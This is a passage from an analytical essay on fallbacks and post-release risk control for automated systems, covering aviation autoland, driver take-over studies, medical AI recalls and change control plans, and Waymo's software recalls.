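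A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. Autoland switched itself on and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, in its first use in a real emergency. Early reports that the pilot was incapacitated were based on the system's automatic radio message. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later explained that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They chose to leave Autoland on because they faced mountains, cloud, icing and an unexplained fault.

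The landing therefore showed that the system works, but not how it would have performed without capable pilots supervising it. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its certification tests.

Autoland also has advantages that a robotaxi lacks. A runway is a mapped place built for landing, and air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. The stopped aircraft blocks the runway, but others can usually land elsewhere. If 50 aircraft in one area needed Autoland at the same time, its assumptions might fail as those of the robotaxi fleets did.

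### The case for a human fallback

People can deal with situations that no designer anticipated. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways airliner just after take-off from New York. The captain judged that no runway was within reach and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Most drivers would also understand a police officer who waved them onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, but a robotaxi can follow its program correctly and still block the ambulance.

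People also tend to fail for different reasons than neural networks do. When low sun hides a runway from a camera, a pilot who knows where the runway should be may not be fooled. Accident reports make human fallback look worse than it is, because investigators study failures and seldom study the many occasions when people correct a fault.

The classic objection to relying on a human fallback comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases the machine cannot handle. People then get little practice, have to watch a system that almost never fails, and must take over when the situation is hardest to understand. By her argument, the human fallback gets worse as the automation improves.

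### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies, mostly in driving simulators. On average, drivers first responded about 2.7 seconds after a take-over request or the event that made a take-over necessary. Group averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly when holding a phone or another device, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a take-over in the experiment.

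The average response time of 2.7 seconds is well below the 10 seconds in Regulation 157, but the slowest drivers matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that response times vary more in groups with a longer average. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and cars make a million transition demands a year. Only one or two drivers a year would need more than 10 seconds if response times follow a normal distribution, but about 2,700 would if they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of slow responses. An experiment with 50 drivers is too small to show which distribution is right.

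Drivers also take longer to regain control than to touch the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Wörle and colleagues (2020) let drivers fall asleep in a simulator and found that they reacted more slowly and drove worse after a take-over than drivers who had been awake.

Watching the road does not guarantee a response either. On a test track, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

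Researchers can use simulators to repeat a dangerous event safely and to assign drivers at random to a phone or no phone, so simulators are good for showing which conditions slow people down. They are less reliable for absolute times, because participants know that they cannot be hurt and that something will probably happen within the hour, unlike a driver whose car has worked perfectly for two years. The test-track result suggests that the simulator times could be too short.

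Under Regulation 157, the driver is the first fallback, and the car stops by itself if the driver does not respond. This is a sensible use of people, because a driver who takes over spares everyone a stop on the motorway.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had no such second fallback. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which left the aircraft without stall protection. The measurements became valid again within about a minute, and the aircraft was otherwise sound.

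The captain was resting, which left the two co-pilots alone in the cockpit. One of them pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. According to the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the aircraft left its normal flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people aboard died.

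The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. The warnings also misled them. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again.

The accident is strong evidence that an abrupt handover can overwhelm trained professionals, and the 737 MAX crews faced similarly confusing warnings. But the accident is weak evidence of how often this happens. The BEA knew of more than a dozen earlier cases in which long-range Airbus aircraft lost valid airspeed measurements in cruise and the crews flew on safely. Crews were a fairly good fallback for this fault, but not good enough for a failure that could destroy an aircraft.

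A machine could have done little instead, because the autopilot relied on the same blocked probes. The crew had a better fallback, which was to hold a known pitch and engine thrust. This keeps an aircraft flying safely without any airspeed reading. Simulator practice could have made that response familiar.

### The Uber test car

A person whose only job is to monitor an automated system may stop paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

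The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. When it detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, Uber's software suppressed any emergency response for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent harsh braking for false alarms. The operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash.

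Uber's engineers had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the automated system was driving, partly to keep the two systems from interfering. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The car therefore already had a simple automatic fallback, which Uber had replaced with a person.

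The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. At 39 mph, a car covers nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, so an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. The case shows that a company should not rely on steady attention without measuring it, though it does not show that people cannot supervise a car.

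### Lost skills

A faded skill takes longer to recover than lapsed attention, which can return in a second. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctor is the fallback if the software is unavailable.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

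| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

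The cause is less certain, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over equal periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried. In the last row, doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than the same centres had found without it a few months before, although randomised trials generally show that AI increases detection. Either the loss of skill was larger than the software's benefit, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

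Three months is also a short time for experts who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They might instead have become less vigilant on days without AI, which practice or a reminder could quickly reverse. Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and later testing doctors at every centre unaided on similar patients. If detection fell only at the centres with AI, and stayed low for weeks after the software was switched off, doctors would need regular unaided practice to remain a dependable fallback.

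### Remote assistance

A driverless car can stop and wait for a remote operator to judge what it should do. The operator is under less time pressure than a driver in the seat, because the car has usually stopped before the operator has to decide anything. One operator can also serve many vehicles, which makes driverless taxis affordable.

Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the remote operator may not drive. The operator can confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes, or ask the car to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Because the car still steers and brakes itself, it does not need a perfect video link, but it cannot move away if its driving system no longer works. According to Kröger and Brettin, Swiss law in that case allows only a driver at the scene to move it.

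Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a private automated car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flooding, a power failure, a software error and a lost radio connection. The operator has to find out which one was responsible, check that it no longer applies, and decide whether rejoining the traffic is less risky than staying put. This may require seeing inside the car and talking to its passengers. The operator may be looking after several cars and may have had nothing to do for the previous hour. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, but expect fewer as operators gain experience.

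If a lost connection caused the stop, the remote operator cannot help. A car that relies on remote assistance therefore needs an independent onboard fallback for this kind of fault, which experts suspected in Wuhan.

The operators can also run out of capacity. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 taxis, each of which asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Twelve operators can answer 1,440 requests an hour, more than the 1,000 they receive. If a power cut triples the rate at which moving cars ask for help, the queue grows until only 480 cars are still moving, because 480 cars at three requests an hour produce the 1,440 that the operators can answer. The other 520 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 22 minutes for an answer.

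Doubling the number of operators would cut the number of waiting cars to about 40. So would halving the number of requests, which Waymo's update aims to reduce. A company that staffs for its average hour will therefore have too few operators in an emergency, but it doesn't need one for every car.

Regulators have only begun to address outside help for automated cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal for the next version of the UN rules. It counts 19 references to remote functions in the text prepared for adoption in 2026, but that text defined only remote termination. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for moving a car after it has stopped, and none for removing one that cannot be repaired on the spot. They conclude that outside help is indispensable at least while automated cars are new.

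### Choosing a fallback

Some fallbacks are too slow for the time available. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, a machine has to brake, because even a quick driver may need 2 or 3 seconds and a remote operator needs longer. Once the car has stopped, a person is often better at deciding what to do next. The open questions are how often each fallback leaves the system in a dangerous state, and whether it still works when many systems need it at once.

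Companies could record the location and duration of every automatic stop, and whatever it blocked. If 3,000 stops in varied conditions included none in a dangerous place, an operator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 stops ends in one. A large fleet could collect that many fairly quickly. Regulators would first have to define "dangerous place", because otherwise each company would judge its own stops. SAE found that the UN text lacks such a definition.

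Counting individual stops would not reveal the danger of many cars stopping at once. To test for that, an operator could cut the data connection to 100 cars on a closed site and time how long they take to clear a route for a fire engine. If they can clear it without the connection, remote assistance is a useful addition; otherwise, the operator should limit how many cars it sends into one district.

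The most useful experiment on drivers would use ordinary cars that already meet Regulation 157. Manufacturers could issue occasional unannounced transition demands in light traffic to drivers who have used the system for months, and publish the slowest responses as well as the average. The automatic stop would protect drivers who did not respond. If one driver in 100 needed more than 10 seconds, drivers would still be useful as a first fallback, but no designer could justify relying on them alone.

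An airliner over an ocean cannot stop quickly or count on a connection to a remote operator, so its crew will remain part of the fallback for some time. Airlines could test that fallback by simulating an unannounced loss of airspeed readings during simulator sessions on other subjects, then comparing pilots who practise manual flying every month with those who practise twice a year. A large difference would show how much practice the fallback needs. If monthly practice made no difference and many crews lost control, manufacturers would need to build an automatic response that does not depend on the airspeed probes.

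## Does risk control hold after release?

A safety assessment describes a system as it was when engineers assessed it. After release, programmers update the software and the conditions of use change, for example when a hospital admits different patients or road crews close lanes. IEC 61508 requires a changed system to return to an earlier phase of its lifecycle, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to keep collecting data after release. A plant may change its pressure trip once in several years, but a developer can retrain a model every month. If each change requires a new assessment, the developer must either assess the model very often or rarely change it.

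### Changes approved in advance

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices, makers generally lock the model once it is authorised, so that it no longer changes. Its accuracy can still fall as patients and equipment change.

To make updates easier, the FDA accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes future changes when it applies for authorisation. The FDA reviews these changes together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe each modification, the method for developing, testing and releasing it, and its likely effect on safety and effectiveness. The FDA also expects makers to explain how they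 will monitor an updated device in use and tell users what has changed.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, has such a plan, and its maker has used the plan to update the model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The retrained model had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The maker also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular patient groups.

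That last comparison can let small losses add up over successive updates. If each version may detect 2 percentage points fewer of the sick patients in a group than the version before, five updates could lower the detection rate from 85% to 75% and all pass. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this decline for patients as a whole, but not necessarily within each group.

A maker can release a planned change without a new review only by following the plan exactly, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain. A plan does not cover new medical uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

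Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). About a quarter of those plans had no reported arrangement for notifying users.

One drawback is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying. A maker can foresee a new model of scanner, but probably not a new disease that looks similar on a scan. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem with the European Commission's proposal to add such plans to EU device law. The AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

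### Recalls of medical AI

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require a trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database. It linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, 79 of which (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

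The pattern is similar when each device is counted only once, so that a few devices with many recalls can't distort that figure. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance. The rate of first recalls then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may pressure these companies to launch early, though larger companies may also be better at finding faults.

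In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 903 devices from the same FDA list, so their study checks the earlier analysis more than it adds new evidence. They counted 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall.

| Device | Share recalled |
|---|---|
| With a clinical study | 2.6% |
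| Without a clinical study | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 7.2% |
| Software only | 2.1% |
| Software combined with equipment | 12.1% |

The last two rows suggest another explanation for the first three, since equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, devices with missing study information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall. The plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Testing a device on patients before release is still sensible, but these data do not show how many recalls it would prevent.

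Recalls are also an imperfect measure of how well the AI works. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards. A maker that monitors its device closely may also recall it more often than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues attributed only two recalls to changes made after clearance, but this is weak evidence that updates are safe, because few of these devices had changed much.

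### Failures that produce no report

American medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 such reports, which they linked to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the person reporting did not attribute the death to the device.

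*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar concentration, with 489 reports for 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may have worked well, or their users may not have noticed or reported errors. The database also doesn't record how often doctors used each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

A more basic problem is that some errors can't be seen in individual cases, so even complete forms would miss them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score has no malfunction to report. A gradual loss of accuracy is just as hard to see. Detecting either problem requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many patients.

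Many hospitals have not checked their predictive models on their own patients, although they have the records to do so. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Roughly a quarter of all the hospitals surveyed were therefore using models without a local accuracy check. The figures are self-reported, and a single check at installation does not show that a hospital continued to monitor the model.

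Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In a well-known local check, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

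They measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the threshold themselves, but the 0.63 score does not depend on a threshold.

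Those results come from an earlier version of the model. In 2022 Epic revised it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's patients better. It also gives each hospital a different model, so a good result in Michigan is weaker evidence that a Texas hospital's model will work.

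### Waymo's recalls

Waymo can respond to faults faster than most device makers because it owns all its cars and can update them remotely. Its recalls are therefore a useful test of what fast updates can achieve.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025, Waymo cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

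The two parts could be dangerous in combination even if neither was faulty by itself. An impact analysis is meant to find this kind of problem.

Waymo's own monitoring caught the first event on 22 September, and the company finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November, eight weeks later. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had roughly a 40% chance of missing the fault. A few tests with a school bus on a closed road might have found it.

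On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update was an adequate remedy for the school bus violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

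The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period afterwards was much longer. About eight school weeks passed between the first known event and the completed update, and roughly 35 between the update and the query. If half the incidents had fallen in each period, the weekly rate would have dropped by about three-quarters. If the later incidents had all occurred by March, within about 15 school weeks, the rate would have dropped by only about half. More than half came after the update, so the real improvement would be smaller than in these examples, unless growth in the fleet offset the difference. Outsiders cannot work out the real improvement without the number of incidents and the miles driven.

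At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. An update to the driving software alone might not prevent this kind of failure, because the car had stopped correctly and the error came from the human fallback.

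Waymo could have protected children in the meantime by keeping its cars away from school buses, as Austin's school district asked. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented incidents in a message asking Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

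Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in two recalls in 2026. The first came after an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo barred its cars from conditions with a higher risk of such flooding, before it had a permanent remedy.

The second concerned construction zones on freeways, where Waymo had offered rides only since November 2025, according to EVwire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.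 Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall in June, and began returning cars to freeways with new software on 25 June.

| Fault | Cars recalled | Software affected | First fleet-wide protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | Releases from August 2025 | New software, starting 44 days after the first known event |
| Flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | Versions since March 2022 | Restricted driving on the same day |
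| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Versions since March 2022 | Restricted freeway driving one day after the May events |

A restriction can work within hours because engineers only need to know the conditions in which the fault occurs. It also leaves the driving software unchanged, so it is much less likely than an update to introduce a new fault. But it reduces service, which may explain why a company would prefer to wait for new software.

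### Going back to an earlier version

Another quick response is to restore software that worked before. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in an elevator and aileron computer running a recent software version.

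On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, and EASA made the action compulsory with an emergency airworthiness directive. On most aircraft, technicians reloaded the previous software version, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed different hardware. Airlines dealt with nearly all the aircraft within a few days.

Returning to the earlier version worked because the vulnerability was in the newer one. The earlier version had a long record on the same type of aircraft, and neither the controls nor the atmosphere had changed since airlines last used it. Engineers also knew what they would lose by removing the update. Regulators could reach every operator and forbid further passenger flights until the work was done.

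Developers can usually restore a retrained model's old parameters just as easily, but the result may not be safe. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the maker retrains its model because the old version misreads the new images. If the retrained version turns out to miss small tumours, restoring the old one brings back the misreadings. The maker would have to withdraw the model or limit it to images from the old scanner.

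Some faults are present in every version, so returning to an earlier one doesn't remove them. Waymo could in principle have removed the school-bus fault by restoring the software from before August 2025, but it would have lost whatever the newer release had improved. The recall for floods and construction zones covered software going back to 2022, so an earlier release was not an obvious fix. A model that keeps learning in service may have no tested earlier version unless its developer regularly saves and tests copies.

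Developers who want to rely on reversion therefore have to maintain the old version as a fallback. They need to store the model with the programs that prepare its inputs and the thresholds applied to its outputs. They also need to test it regularly on current data, because a version that was safe two years ago may have become unsafe without anyone changing it.

### Do updates make AI safer?

People who favour fast updates argue that a locked model causes harm because its weaknesses go uncorrected. When one car meets a new hazard, the company can teach every car to handle it within weeks, which no one can do with human drivers. Waymo achieved its low injury rate over a long series of releases, so frequent updates are at least compatible with good safety. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports the company's argument that recall procedures do not suit software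 that improves continuously.

Their opponents reply that the safety record comes from versions no longer in use. A fleet that covers two million miles a week at 25 miles per hour drives 80,000 hours a week, so a release in service for eight weeks collects 640,000 hours. By the 3 ÷ n formula, a perfect record over that time supports a dangerous failure rate no lower than about five per million hours. If each release starts from zero, the company never demonstrates a lower rate, however long it operates.

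The opponents' argument goes too far if taken literally. An update to a taxi's route planning does not invalidate the evidence about its brakes, and tests on old cases can show that most of a model's outputs have not changed. But it is hard to know which evidence still applies after an update. Waymo's August release changed how cars predicted other vehicles' movements, and an effect on how they stopped for school buses was easy to overlook.

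Whether updating is worthwhile also depends on how quickly engineers find the faults it introduces. Suppose a release removes a fault that causes two incidents a year, but has a one-in-ten chance of introducing one that causes an incident every week until engineers fix it. If finding and fixing the new fault takes eight weeks, the release adds 0.8 incidents on average and needs almost five months to offset them. If it takes two weeks, the release adds 0.2 incidents and needs about five weeks. A company that issues a similar release every month would reduce incidents over time in both cases, but the slower detection would expose the public to four times as many incidents from new faults.

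This reasoning works for incidents that are fairly frequent and mild, such as a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. It is much less reassuring for a fault that could destroy an aircraft, because the first sign of the fault could be the accident. For functions where such a fault is possible, the opponents have the better case, and developers should change the software rarely and repeat most of the assessment when they do.

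Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm but slows detection. If 5% of the fleet had received the August release, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and taken an average of 12 weeks to receive one school-bus citation. Developers therefore also need tests aimed at particular hazards, and [runtime monitors](#) that record near-misses as well as violations.

Companies already hold much of the data that could settle the dispute. For each software version, they could publish the distance driven, the number of incidents of each kind, and whether each fault was new or had existed in earlier versions. If, across several companies and dozens of releases, new versions fixed a greater number of dangerous faults than they introduced, regulators would have good reason to make updates easier. If a pattern like that of August 2025 recurred every few releases, that would be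 a reason to require an independent review before each release.

In medicine, researchers could randomly assign hospitals that use the same device to receive either regular updates under a change control plan or a locked model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 87% sensitivity, they would need about 1,800 patients with the disease in each group, and more if results varied between hospitals. They would also have to confirm each diagnosis independently, because the missing reports are why the question is still open.
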